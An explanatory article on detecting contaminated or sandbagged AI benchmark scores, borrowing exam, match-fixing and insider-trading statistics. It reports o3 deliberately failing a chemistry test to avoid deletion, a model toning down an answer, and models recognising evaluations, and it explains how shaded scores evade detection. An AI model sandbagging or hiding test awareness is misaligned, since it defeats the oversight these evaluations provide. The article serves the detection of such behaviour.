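# Statistical Forensics from Exams, Sport and Finance Applied to AI Evaluation Results

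## Why cheats avoid perfect results, and the statistics needed to catch them

Statistical forensics looks for signs of tampering in results themselves, such as exam answers, match scores or a fund's monthly returns. Exam boards, sports regulators and financial investigators use it when they have no witness or want to know where to look for one. The same methods are now useful in artificial intelligence because people judge AI systems largely by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of items that a system gets right. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) observes that scores on safety benchmarks drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, and *Evaluation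 Awareness* (O'Brien) points out that all three tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds that test results inform.

Anyone with a stake in a score has a reason to distort it. Everyone checks a perfect result, so a careful cheat stops short of one. A result is shaded if its producer deliberately made it less extreme than it could have been, to avoid suspicion or some other consequence. An investigator who looks only at the total will miss shading. It is easier to detect from which items were right, how the misses are distributed, or how steady investment returns are from month to month.

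### Three kinds of distortion

A score can be too high because the candidate had advance access to questions or answers, which testing specialists call preknowledge. In December 2026, Malaysia told more than 420,000 candidates to resit five of the eight papers in its school-leaving examination after a leak. Hassan (2026) reports in *Malaysia's exam leak leaves students demoralised and parents angry* that the resits were ordered because the Education Ministry could not tell how many candidates had seen the leaked pages.

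The AI counterpart is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Much of the text that language models learn from is scraped from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: scrapers collect the benchmark's own files, they collect blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, or the items appear in question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for exact text search across internet-sized collections, found that most of the contaminated entries it detected contained the question and answer together, word for word. Restricting access to a benchmark gives limited protection because copies spread through code repositories and forums, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*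 (2026) adds that larger models have more capacity to memorise their training data.

Memorisation means reproducing an answer from training data instead of working it out. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation, because a system may have trained on an item and still fail it or solve it by reasoning. But some results are hard to explain without memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI staff thought almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 still mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, and roughly identified the software version that introduced it. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either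 the original human fix or verbatim details of the task text for at least some tasks.

A score can also be too low because the test-taker held back. In basketball this is called point-shaving, where players take bribes to make their team do worse than the spread, the margin bookmakers have set for the game. *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, describes a recent scheme that involved more than 39 college players. The fixers generally picked players on underdog teams, presumably because few people are surprised when an underdog loses by more than expected.

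Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI system on an evaluation. Intent is hard to establish because a low score may equally come from real inability or from poor elicitation (the prompting, training or other work meant to bring out a system's full ability). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) reports an exercise in which one team built models that underperformed on purpose and another tried to identify them. Better elicitation also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after more effort did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

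Cheats also adjust scores to look ordinary. Mark Riddell sat American college entrance exams for the children of wealthy parents, or corrected their answers afterwards. He could get near-perfect marks, but CNN's *The college admissions scam's test-taking guru pleads guilty* (2019) reports that the organiser told him not to raise a student's score more than 30% above their practice score. A prosecutor called the target "impressive -- but not too impressive". In finance, a fund that fed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff ranked 240th of 423 on five-year returns but reported a loss in only four of 139 months, according to figures from Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001). An AI system that has come across an answer can likewise make its response less impressive, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in one incident.

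An adjusted score has usually been distorted in another way already. Riddell's scores, for example, were inflated first and then trimmed. An adjusted score is the hardest kind to catch on the measure the cheat had in mind, because the cheat chose the number to pass there. It is easier to catch on measures the cheat forgot or could not control. Madoff's returns were moderate in size, but their smoothness puzzled professional investors.

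### The developer's motives and the model's behaviour

A student who submits leaked answers normally knows it. An AI evaluation involves both the developer, who trains and promotes the system, and the system itself, which produces the answers. A distortion in the results can start with either or with neither.

Developers have a commercial reason to want high scores, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists the deliberate inclusion of benchmark items in training among the known routes of contamination. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process, involving no leaked items, in which researchers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark until those techniques suit the benchmark better than the skill it stands for. Developers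 could also have reason to want low scores. If a high result on a test of dangerous capabilities brings costly safeguards or a delayed release, a developer gains from a score just under the threshold, or from not trying very hard to elicit a higher one.

When sandbagging arises in the model itself, the developer may be the one misled. According to O'Brien, the likely reason for it is that a system that recognises a test may also recognise that a high score would lead to scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test whose materials included a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and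 colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that underperforming is the optimal policy for a rational agent in a simplified setting where it risks deactivation for what it reveals. The agent needs only a goal that deactivation would frustrate, not malice or a hidden personality.

It is debatable how much the experiments prove about spontaneous behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, distinguishes studies in which researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers from studies in which they stated a consequence, such as no deployment for any model that got more than half the answers right, and left the model to respond. Studies of the first kind show that a model can underperform selectively, but they are poor evidence that it would do so unprompted. The answer sheets from the two kinds of study may look identical, and no statistic computed from the answers alone can show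 why the model gave wrong answers.

### The logic that the tests share

Every test in this field begins with an honest model, a statistical description of the results expected if nobody had interfered. (The term does not refer to an AI model's honesty.) *Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results* (He, Meadows and Black, 2018), a review for England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes two ways to get one. An investigator can derive the expected pattern from an equation or take it from the results of other test-takers.

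Detecting cheating also requires a measure of how far results depart from the honest model. In 2023 the organisers of the United States medical licensing exam, acting on anonymous tips, compared a test centre in Nepal with more than 400 others around the world. According to court documents reported by The Hospitalist (2024), the Nepal centre averaged 240 on the first part of the exam in 2022, and no other centre averaged above 227. The other centres served as the honest model, and the gap in averages was one of several measures of departure.

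The investigator then has to choose how large a departure to act on. The false-positive rate is the share of honest results that the test wrongly flags, and power is the share of tampered results that it catches. For a given test, a threshold that raises power also raises the false-positive rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed how well each of 171 AI models' answers fitted its estimated ability and set the threshold to flag the worst-fitting 10%, about 17 models that they had no particular reason to suspect. They call that 10% a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor will re-examine needlessly. That rate is reasonable when re-examination means running a model again, but far too high when it means voiding a doctor's exam result. Power is harder to state as a single figure because it depends on how the cheating was done, and a test that nearly always catches copying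 may miss almost all cases of preknowledge.

The probability that an honest test-taker would produce a given result is different from the probability that a test-taker with that result is honest. Accusing someone of cheating requires the second probability, which also depends on how common tampering is among those tested and how well tampering would explain the particular pattern. If a test flags results that only one honest test-taker in a thousand would produce, it will flag about 420 of 420,000 honest candidates.

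Suspicious results can also have innocent causes, other than chance, that the honest model leaves out. He and colleagues list careless slips, lucky guesses and "creative responding", where a strong candidate reads too much into an easy question and gets it wrong. For AI systems, faulty tests are another important cause. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for its contaminated predecessor, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, which could make an honest system look as if it were sandbagging, and others passed incomplete solutions, which could make it look as if it were cheating. Investigators therefore treat a statistical flag as a reason to investigate, not as a finding that misconduct occurred.

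### Item response theory

For a test made up of items, the honest model usually comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are measured on the same scale, where analysts commonly put the average test-taker at 0 and make one unit equal to one standard deviation of ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty level.

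An item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 is somewhat hard for the average test-taker (θ = 0). At θ = 0 the exponent is 1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/5.48, or 18%. The chance is 50% at θ = 1 and 95% at θ = 3. With a discrimination of a = 0.5 and the same difficulty, the chance rises to 38% at θ = 0 and falls to 73% at θ = 3, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of the test-taker's ability.

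The strong test-taker at θ = 3 will miss the original item about one time in twenty, so a single miss means little. But the standard model treats answers as independent once ability is fixed, so the probabilities multiply, and someone of that ability would be extremely unlikely to miss thirty out of a hundred such items. An examiner who thinks a paper looks wrong can use the equation to calculate how improbable its answers are and compare the result with a threshold.

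Under the two-parameter model, a very weak test-taker's chance of answering correctly approaches zero, but blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. A three-parameter model accounts for guessing by adding a minimum chance of success. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the extra parameter improved the fit on only one of their eight safety benchmarks. This result may not carry over to multiple-choice exams, because most of the eight benchmarks score whether a model refuses a request, where there is little to guess.

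### How AI systems differ from people as test-takers

The values of a and b have to be estimated from data. Exam boards have plenty, because thousands of candidates, or hundreds of thousands in Malaysia, answer the same questions. Bookmakers have thousands of matches. AI evaluators have many items but few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled 192 language models and 5,255 items, which they believe to be the largest analysis of its kind for safety tests, but their estimates still suffered from having too few models. They split the models into two halves, fitted the equation to each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of it. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%. The sample is also effectively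 smaller than 192, since 36 of the models came from the Chinese company Alibaba and closely related models are unlikely to err independently.

An honest comparison group may matter more than a large one. An exam board can usually assume that most candidates did not cheat, so it can use their answers to define what is normal. If every leading AI model has trained on the same leaked items, those items are estimated to be easier than they are. The baseline for honest performance then includes the contamination, and no model stands out from its peers.

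However, AI evaluators have some freedoms that exam boards lack, such as being able to repeat a test many times. OpenAI ran its o3 model on coding tasks 64 independent times to find those it did not solve consistently. A human candidate would tire and remember the questions, but an AI system can start each run with no trace of the last one unless someone has stored it or trained on it. Repetition helps to separate random slips from systematic failures, because only the systematic ones persist across runs. It does not make up for the shortage of test-takers, since 64 runs of one model measure that model precisely but give almost no information about how hard an item is for others.

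The evaluator can also change the test at will. Malaysia's candidates must wait until January for their new papers, but an evaluator can reword an item or write a held-out variant, a new version of similar difficulty that the system cannot have seen, and run it the same afternoon. The evaluator can also change the stakes by deleting the note about high-scoring models from a chemistry test and running it again, which takes a minute, whereas no exam board can make a candidate sincerely believe that a final exam does not count. An evaluator with access to a system's internal workings can disturb the system itself, though O'Brien reports that outside evaluators often lack the access and the time, which leaves them with black-box tests, those that use only inputs and outputs. Most research on sandbagging has used these freedoms to recover hidden ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) identifies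 the remaining problem of recognising from the answers alone that a model is performing below its capability.

Finally, AI evaluators have to allow for systems that behave differently when tested, a problem exam statistics never had to address because a person sitting an exam always knows that it is an exam. O'Brien cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions. A repeated or altered test provides evidence about a system's ordinary behaviour only if the alteration does not reveal that it is a test.

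## Forecasting the honest result: betting odds, abnormal returns and predicted benchmark scores

Betting monitors and stock-market regulators compare what happened with a forecast of the honest result, and investigate large gaps. An AI evaluator can do the same with a benchmark score, but the forecasts are less precise and the evaluator has less evidence to use alongside them.

### Betting odds

Betting odds are a kind of forecast. Decimal odds of 2.50 return €2.50 for every €1 staked, so they imply a 40% chance of winning (1/2.50), or slightly less once the bookmaker's profit margin is removed. Forrest and McHale (2019) describe in *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* how monitors use odds to look for fixed matches. A statistical model calculates the chance of each outcome and updates it during the match. Software compares these chances in real time with the odds on betting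 websites around the world, and when they diverge, analysts investigate and judge how likely a fix is. Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrity at Stake* that the model's forecast and the odds should stay close in an honest match because the model and the bettors use the same public information.

Suppose the model predicts 2.7 goals in a match, spread evenly over 90 minutes, and the home team leads 2–0 after 75. The model predicts an average of 0.45 goals in the remaining 15 minutes. If goals arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is 1 − exp(−0.45), or 36%. A bookmaker with a 5% margin should then offer odds of about 2.63 on another goal. Instead, bookmakers are offering 1.60, which implies a 60% chance once the margin is removed. Those odds would be fair only if goals were arriving at twice the predicted rate.

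Five minutes later nobody has scored. The model's figure has dropped to 26%, so the odds should have lengthened to about 3.7, but they have shortened to 1.50. An analyst would look for an innocent reason, such as an injured goalkeeper or a team that needs one more goal to qualify for the next round. If there isn't one, the odds have probably shortened because people are betting heavily on another goal and bookmakers are trying to limit their losses.

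If the goal then comes, it proves very little, because an honest match would have produced one 36% of the time. The evidence is the money bet before the goal, so monitoring can also expose fixes that leave the winner unchanged, such as point-shaving.

In a market with a lot of money in it, however, a fixer's bets may be too small a share of the total to move the odds, so Winkelmann and colleagues forecast the stakes instead. They used records from a large European bookmaker for 1,097 matches in Serie B, Italy's second division, which has a history of fixing scandals. Their model predicts how much money bettors will place on each team in each minute. It accounts for the team's popularity, its chance of winning before the match, the score, red cards, recent goals and a general level of market activity that carries over from one minute to the next. When a team's opponent gets a red card, the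 expected stakes on that team roughly triple, and a model that ignored red cards would flag the surge as suspicious.

Even with all this information, honest betting is hard to predict. In the fitted model, a stake 2.6 times the typical prediction is only one standard deviation high. Extreme stakes are also far more common than under a normal distribution. The fitted figures imply that stakes are more than 100 times the typical prediction in about one minute per thousand. The data contain roughly 190,000 observations, each covering one team in one minute when somebody placed a bet, so about 200 such surges would be expected without any fixing. But unusually heavy betting on a team just before it scores is hard to explain innocently, because earlier research that Winkelmann and colleagues cite found that neither bettors nor bookmakers anticipate goals.

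Bettors can also be wrong. *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, a study of odds around the first goal of a match, found that the odds understated an outsider's chances of winning after it had scored late. A monitor that treated every mispriced match as suspicious would also flag ordinary human error.

### How reliable the monitoring is

Sportradar, which monitors betting for sports federations, says its Universal Fraud Detection System tracks the odds at more than 600 bookmakers and receives data on individual accounts' stakes. Sportradar's *Integrity In Action 2025* (2026) reports 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025.

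The best-known outside assessment covers an earlier version. In 2015, Sportradar and UEFA, European football's governing body, asked Forrest and McHale to examine it, according to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*. They looked at the betting data, the mathematical models and the analysts' role. Nicholson reports in *Match-fixing* that Sportradar was then covering more than 31,000 UEFA-area matches a season and reporting about 350 as suspicious. Forrest and McHale concluded that the reported matches were "very likely to have been manipulated" and that analysts often erred on the side of caution.

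That conclusion requires a very low false-positive rate. If the system wrongly reported even 1% of honest matches, it would produce about 310 false reports a season, nearly the whole total of 350. For most of the 350 to be real fixes, the rate has to be below about 0.6%. A forecasting model alone would probably not achieve that, so the analysts' search for innocent explanations is essential. Their caution also means that some fixes go unreported.

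Nobody can check these rates directly, because verified cases of fixing are scarce. Sportradar also had an interest in a favourable assessment, although the Court of Arbitration for Sport later relied on the two professors' findings when it upheld a sanction against the Albanian club Skënderbeu.

### Abnormal returns before news

The time of a goal is known to the second, but in financial markets it is often hard to tell when news broke and who already knew it. The standard tool for this is the event study, which measures how much of a share price's movement around an announcement is not explained by the wider market.

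The analyst first estimates how the share normally behaves, usually from several months of daily returns that end well before the announcement. The abnormal return on day t is then

AR(t) = R(t) − [α + β × M(t)]

where R(t) is the share's return that day and M(t) is the return of the market as a whole. The coefficient β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Adding up the abnormal returns over n days gives the cumulative abnormal return, CAR. If σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns in normal times, a simple test statistic is

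t = CAR / (σ × √n)

Suppose a company's shares have α = 0, β = 1.2 and σ = 1.5%. Over the five days before a takeover bid becomes public, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 9%. The normal return would have been 1.2%, so the CAR is 7.8%. Chance variation over five days has a standard deviation of 1.5% × √5, or about 3.4%, which makes t about 2.3. Only about one ordinary five-day period in a hundred would show a CAR that large.

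A regulator who suspects insider trading would next look at who bought the shares. Leads include accounts that had never traded the share before, purchases of options that pay out only if the price jumps, and links between the buyers and people who knew about the bid. Newspaper rumours and shrewd guesses can also push a price up before a bid is announced.

Two features of the method carry over to AI. The first is that it has a detection limit. In this example, the analyst could not distinguish a 3% price move caused by leaked information from ordinary variation. The second is that the estimation period must end before any leak begins, or the analyst would count some of the insiders' trading as normal behaviour.

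### Predicting a benchmark score

An evaluator can define an abnormal score in the same way, as the actual score minus the forecast. Forecasting works because benchmarks overlap heavily in what they measure. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough to predict most of its scores. The first reflects general capability, and the second reflects the model's relative strengths, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

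Their predictor, BenchPress, starts by converting each percentage score s to log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where a few points represent a larger difference in ability. A shift of 0.2 on the log-odds scale takes a score from 50% to 55%, but from 95% only to about 96%. After putting all the benchmarks on a common scale, BenchPress adds four parts together:

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

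The model's offset is how far its known scores lie above or below the average, and the benchmark's offset is how much easier or harder the benchmark is than average. The correction comes from the two underlying numbers and accounts for cases such as a model that is better at coding than its general level would suggest. BenchPress then converts the total back to a percentage.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. They also ran a harder test that is closer to an evaluator's situation. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its release plus five of its own scores, and the median error rose slightly, to 4.83 points.

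Better mathematics will not remove all of this error, because some of it is in the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points from one run to the next, and that changing the software that runs the test can shift it by more than 5 points. Public scores come from tests run under many different conditions, so an evaluator who runs every test under identical conditions should get more accurate forecasts than public scores allow.

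The median also doesn't reflect the worst misses, which are the ones that lead to false accusations. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested a newer method, MatrixFormer, on the BenchPress data using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Even with 15 known scores for each model, MatrixFormer's error was 0.907 in standardised units, where 1 is roughly the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores across models. It beat kernel ridge regression, an older method that did about as well as always guessing the benchmark's average.

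Another kind of forecast uses a capability index, which condenses many results into one figure for a model's general level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of the index published by the research group Epoch AI, which found a general-capability factor and a remainder that depended on the developer. A developer whose models regularly score higher on certain benchmarks than the index predicts may be good at teaching those skills or may be training too closely on the tests, and the index cannot distinguish the two.

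Evaluators can also predict a model's score from the scores of smaller models in the same family, because performance tends to improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data. This approach is particularly attractive for detecting sandbagging, because a small model may be unable to recognise a test or reason about the consequences of a high score. Its results could therefore serve as the clean estimation period that an event study needs. They are less useful for detecting contamination, since models in the same family usually share much of their training data, including any leaked items.

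A new benchmark may have no earlier scores to forecast from. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict scores from written descriptions alone. The best model, GPT-5, was off by an average of 14.7 points on evaluations from 2023–2024 and 14.8 points on those from 2025. It was more reliable at ranking results from closely matched settings, which helps in choosing what to test but is little use for judging whether a particular score is genuine.

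### The smallest distortion a forecast can detect

The median error is 4.83 points, so half of all forecasts for new models are wrong by more than that, even if every score is honest. If the errors followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 7.2 points, and one honest score in twenty would be more than 14 points from its forecast. The real errors include more extreme misses than a normal distribution would, so a reliable flag probably needs a wider margin. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate a separate 90% prediction interval for each forecast, and evaluators should use those intervals rather than one margin for every benchmark.

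Suppose a developer will not deploy any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model that could score 60% deliberately gives enough wrong answers to score 48%. The deception changes the deployment decision, but the score is not statistically unusual. On the same normal approximation, about one honest model in twenty would fall at least 12 points short of its forecast. Developers now report around 40 benchmarks for a major release, so an entirely honest set of results would include about two shortfalls of this size.

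Larger distortions are easier to catch. If a model is forecast to score 85% and scores 30%, the gap needs an explanation, whether the cause is sandbagging or a fault in the test software. Contamination that adds four or five points to a single benchmark is well within the forecast's normal error.

Combining several benchmarks can help if the same distortion affects all of them. Averaging the gaps on four tests of dangerous knowledge would halve the random error if the errors were independent. They rarely will be, because a model with an unusual weakness in biology will fall short on every biology test.

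The method is also circular, because BenchPress estimates a model's capability from that model's other scores. A model that deliberately underperforms on every benchmark will therefore look weak but consistent. A model trained on the items of many benchmarks will also look consistent, because its inflated scores raise the forecasts for the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research linking the second of their two numbers to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested, which suggests that intensive preparation for a group of benchmarks could also become part of the forecast. They also warn that scores reported by developers may be optimistic. An event study would have a similar problem if it estimated normal returns from a period when insiders were already trading.

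The forecast is therefore most useful when only a few tests are distorted and the evaluator has run the others under trustworthy conditions. A model might answer coding and mathematics questions as well as it can and deliberately underperform only on questions about biological weapons. An ability-shift test applies the same idea to groups of items within a single benchmark.

### What an AI evaluation lacks

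In the invented football match, the monitor had a model's estimate of the chance of another goal, and odds showing that people were betting as if they knew better. An AI evaluator has a forecast of the benchmark score but usually nothing like the betting evidence. Judging a score by its distance from the forecast is like looking for match-fixing in a list of final scores, where honest surprises are common.

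The loss is serious because match-fixing can leave traces in betting even when money was not the motive. Forrest told Nicholson that monitors usually pick up matches fixed to avoid relegation, because the people involved cannot resist betting on them or need the winnings to pay the bribe. An engineer who knows that test items have entered the training data has no comparable market in which to use that knowledge, and neither does a model that plans to fail a test. The closest substitutes are the developer's internal records, such as scores from earlier in training or staff forecasts made before the test. An outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation to see them.

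Real progress also produces abnormal scores. A general improvement causes little trouble because it also raises the scores used to make the forecast. This may be why BenchPress was only slightly less accurate on new models than on hidden scores from existing ones. A sudden advance in one skill is harder to tell apart from memorisation. If a developer finds a much better way to teach mathematical proof, the first model to benefit will far exceed its forecast on proof benchmarks, as would a model that had memorised the answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that reliable predictions depend on having similar models to compare and recent data to learn from. The most advanced models have few peers, so their forecasts are likely to be the least reliable, although these are the models whose high scores evaluators most need to verify.

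Scores on related benchmarks can help distinguish a real gain from a leak. A real gain in mathematical proof should appear on several proof tests, including obscure ones, whereas a leak should mainly affect the benchmarks that leaked. An unexpectedly low score needs different checks, because it may come from a refusal to answer or a software fault. In either case, the evaluator can use the forecast to decide which result to examine first, then look at the individual answers, which are better evidence.

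## Testing for advance access to the questions

Exam boards that suspect a leak compare a candidate's answers to questions that may have leaked with the candidate's answers to questions that almost certainly have not. This comparison uses results on individual questions, whereas a forecast treats a benchmark score as a single number.

### Exposed and secure questions

An exam item is exposed if many earlier candidates have seen it, and secure if few or none have. Many exams contain both kinds because new items are expensive. Wang (2016), in *Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method*, notes that Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE and TOEFL, had estimated about twenty years earlier that one good item cost about $1,000. Exams that run all year therefore reuse items, and early candidates can pass them on to later ones.

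Suppose a test has 30 exposed and 30 secure items of equal difficulty, and a candidate gets 27 of the exposed items right but only 18 of the secure ones. An honest candidate should do about equally well on both halves. The overall success rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%, so the standard error of the difference between the halves is

√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/30 + 1/30)) = 0.112

The actual difference is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Dividing by 0.112 gives z ≈ 2.7, and only about one honest candidate in 270 would score that much higher on the exposed items.

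Now suppose the candidate deliberately misses five of the exposed items. The score on that half drops to 22 and z falls to about 1.1. About one honest candidate in seven would show a gap that large, so no exam board would act on it, and the cheat still gains four marks from the leak.

The secure and exposed items are rarely equally difficult, but item response theory can correct for that. Wang's method estimates a range of plausible abilities for the candidate from the secure answers alone. It uses a range because 10 or 20 secure items give only a rough idea of ability. It then draws an ability from that range, simulates honest answers to the exposed items, and repeats this many times. The method flags the candidate if fewer than 5% of the simulated scores are at least as high as the real one.

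Wang tested this method on simulated cheats whose chance of a correct answer rose by 50 percentage points on every leaked item. With 20 secure items and 20 exposed items, where every exposed item had leaked, the method detected about 93% of cheats of average ability. It detected only 29% to 35% of those two standard deviations above average, who would have answered most of the items correctly anyway. With five items of each kind, it detected about a quarter of cheats of average ability.

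When only 60% of the exposed items had leaked, the method caught fewer than half of the average cheats, even with 20 items of each kind. This gives a rough idea of the effect of shading, because cheats gain no advantage on items that didn't leak or that they deliberately miss. Deliberate misses hide the leak better, because cheats get all of those items wrong but would still get unleaked items right at their normal rate.

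*Advancing test security* warns that most detection methods also depend on knowing which items leaked, and perform significantly worse if the list is wrong or incomplete. In *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe therefore look for the leaked items rather than the candidates who saw them. A leaked item becomes easier and distinguishes less well between strong and weak candidates. Candidates who get it right also tend to get the other leaked items right more often than their ability would explain.

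Zimmermann and colleagues took real answers from 920 applicants to German medical schools and altered them to simulate 10% of the applicants knowing 11 of the 80 items in advance. Checking which items the same applicants tended to get right identified all 11, with no false positives. The method became much less sensitive when fewer than 5% of applicants cheated, and the researchers add that detection becomes difficult again if nearly everyone cheats. The same difficulty arises when every leading AI model has trained on the same leaked items.

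### Updating suspicion after each answer

An investigator can also revise the probability of cheating one answer at a time. McLeod and colleagues developed a method of this kind for adaptive tests, in which a computer picks each question according to the answers so far. Wang sets out the mathematics. Let P be the chance that an honest person of the candidate's ability gets the item right, and m the chance that a cheat has memorised it. A cheat then answers correctly with probability

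m + (1 − m) × P

By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds of cheating by the probability that a cheater answers correctly, divided by P, the probability of a correct answer without cheating. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 1 − m, however hard the item is.

Take m = 0.5 and a candidate with a 30% chance of solving each of ten hard items honestly. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2, and each wrong answer halves them. If the investigator starts with a 1% suspicion, ten correct answers raise it to about 96%. Seven correct answers and three deliberate misses raise it to only 22%. Easy items hardly matter: if the honest chance is 90%, a correct answer multiplies the odds by just 1.06. (The example treats ability as known, whereas the full method revises its estimate of ability along the way.)

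The choice of m matters if cheats may be answering some questions wrong on purpose. With m = 1, a single wrong answer would clear the candidate. A lower value allows for forgetting and deliberate errors, but makes each correct answer weaker evidence of advance access.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that McLeod's method caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3% of honest candidates on a 28-item test with 15 leaked items. Those rates are good for such a short test, but a flag alone does not prove that a candidate cheated. If 100 of 10,000 candidates had cheated, the method would flag 80 cheats and about 300 honest people.

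### Response times

People who have already seen a question usually read and solve it faster, and computer-based exams record the time spent on every question. Missing a few questions on purpose does not hide this speed.

Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016), in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, applied this idea to two real professional exams. They fitted their model of normal answering times to one sample of candidates and used it to check a second sample from late in the exam's use, when leaks were more likely. In one exam, 2 of 111 items looked exposed and 2 of 1,172 candidates showed signs of preknowledge on several items. In the other, an adaptive test, they found nothing suspicious. Nobody knows how many of these candidates had cheated, so the low counts could mean the exams were secure or the method missed most of the cheating.

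A cheat who knows that responses are timed can wait before answering. But to do this convincingly, the cheat must know roughly how long each question normally takes, which is harder to judge than how many questions to get wrong on purpose.

The method transfers poorly to AI because the time a model takes to answer depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model. The length of its written reasoning is a closer equivalent, since a remembered answer needs little working. But models can write unnecessary steps or solve a problem without writing any. The content of the reasoning is often more useful than its length, as when GPT-5.2 mentioned the "edit_only" parameter.

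### New questions of the same difficulty

Unless it retests the candidate, an exam board can use only the secure items already in the exam. An AI evaluator can write secure items after the test, and the best-known example is GSM1k. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic. Human annotators wrote them all without help from a language model, so that no model's training data could influence the new problems.

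Most of the effort went into matching the difficulty of GSM8k. The annotators aimed for the same mix of solution lengths, and the team discarded problems until the answers were of similar size, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The team then checked the match with people. Annotators who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think the new test was harder.

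Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. With about 1,200 problems in each set and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to show larger drops, as they would if they had partly memorised it, though the correlation was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

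Even the most inflated scores were not pure memorisation. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd to clean the data for the largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Wang's simulations similarly show that a leak is hard to detect in a person who hardly needs it. The absence of a drop is therefore evidence that a score reflects real ability, but much weaker evidence that the training data were clean.

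Anthropic used a similar design for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and risks. Anthropic prepared a 100-item remix of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Models scored higher on the new items than on the originals, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

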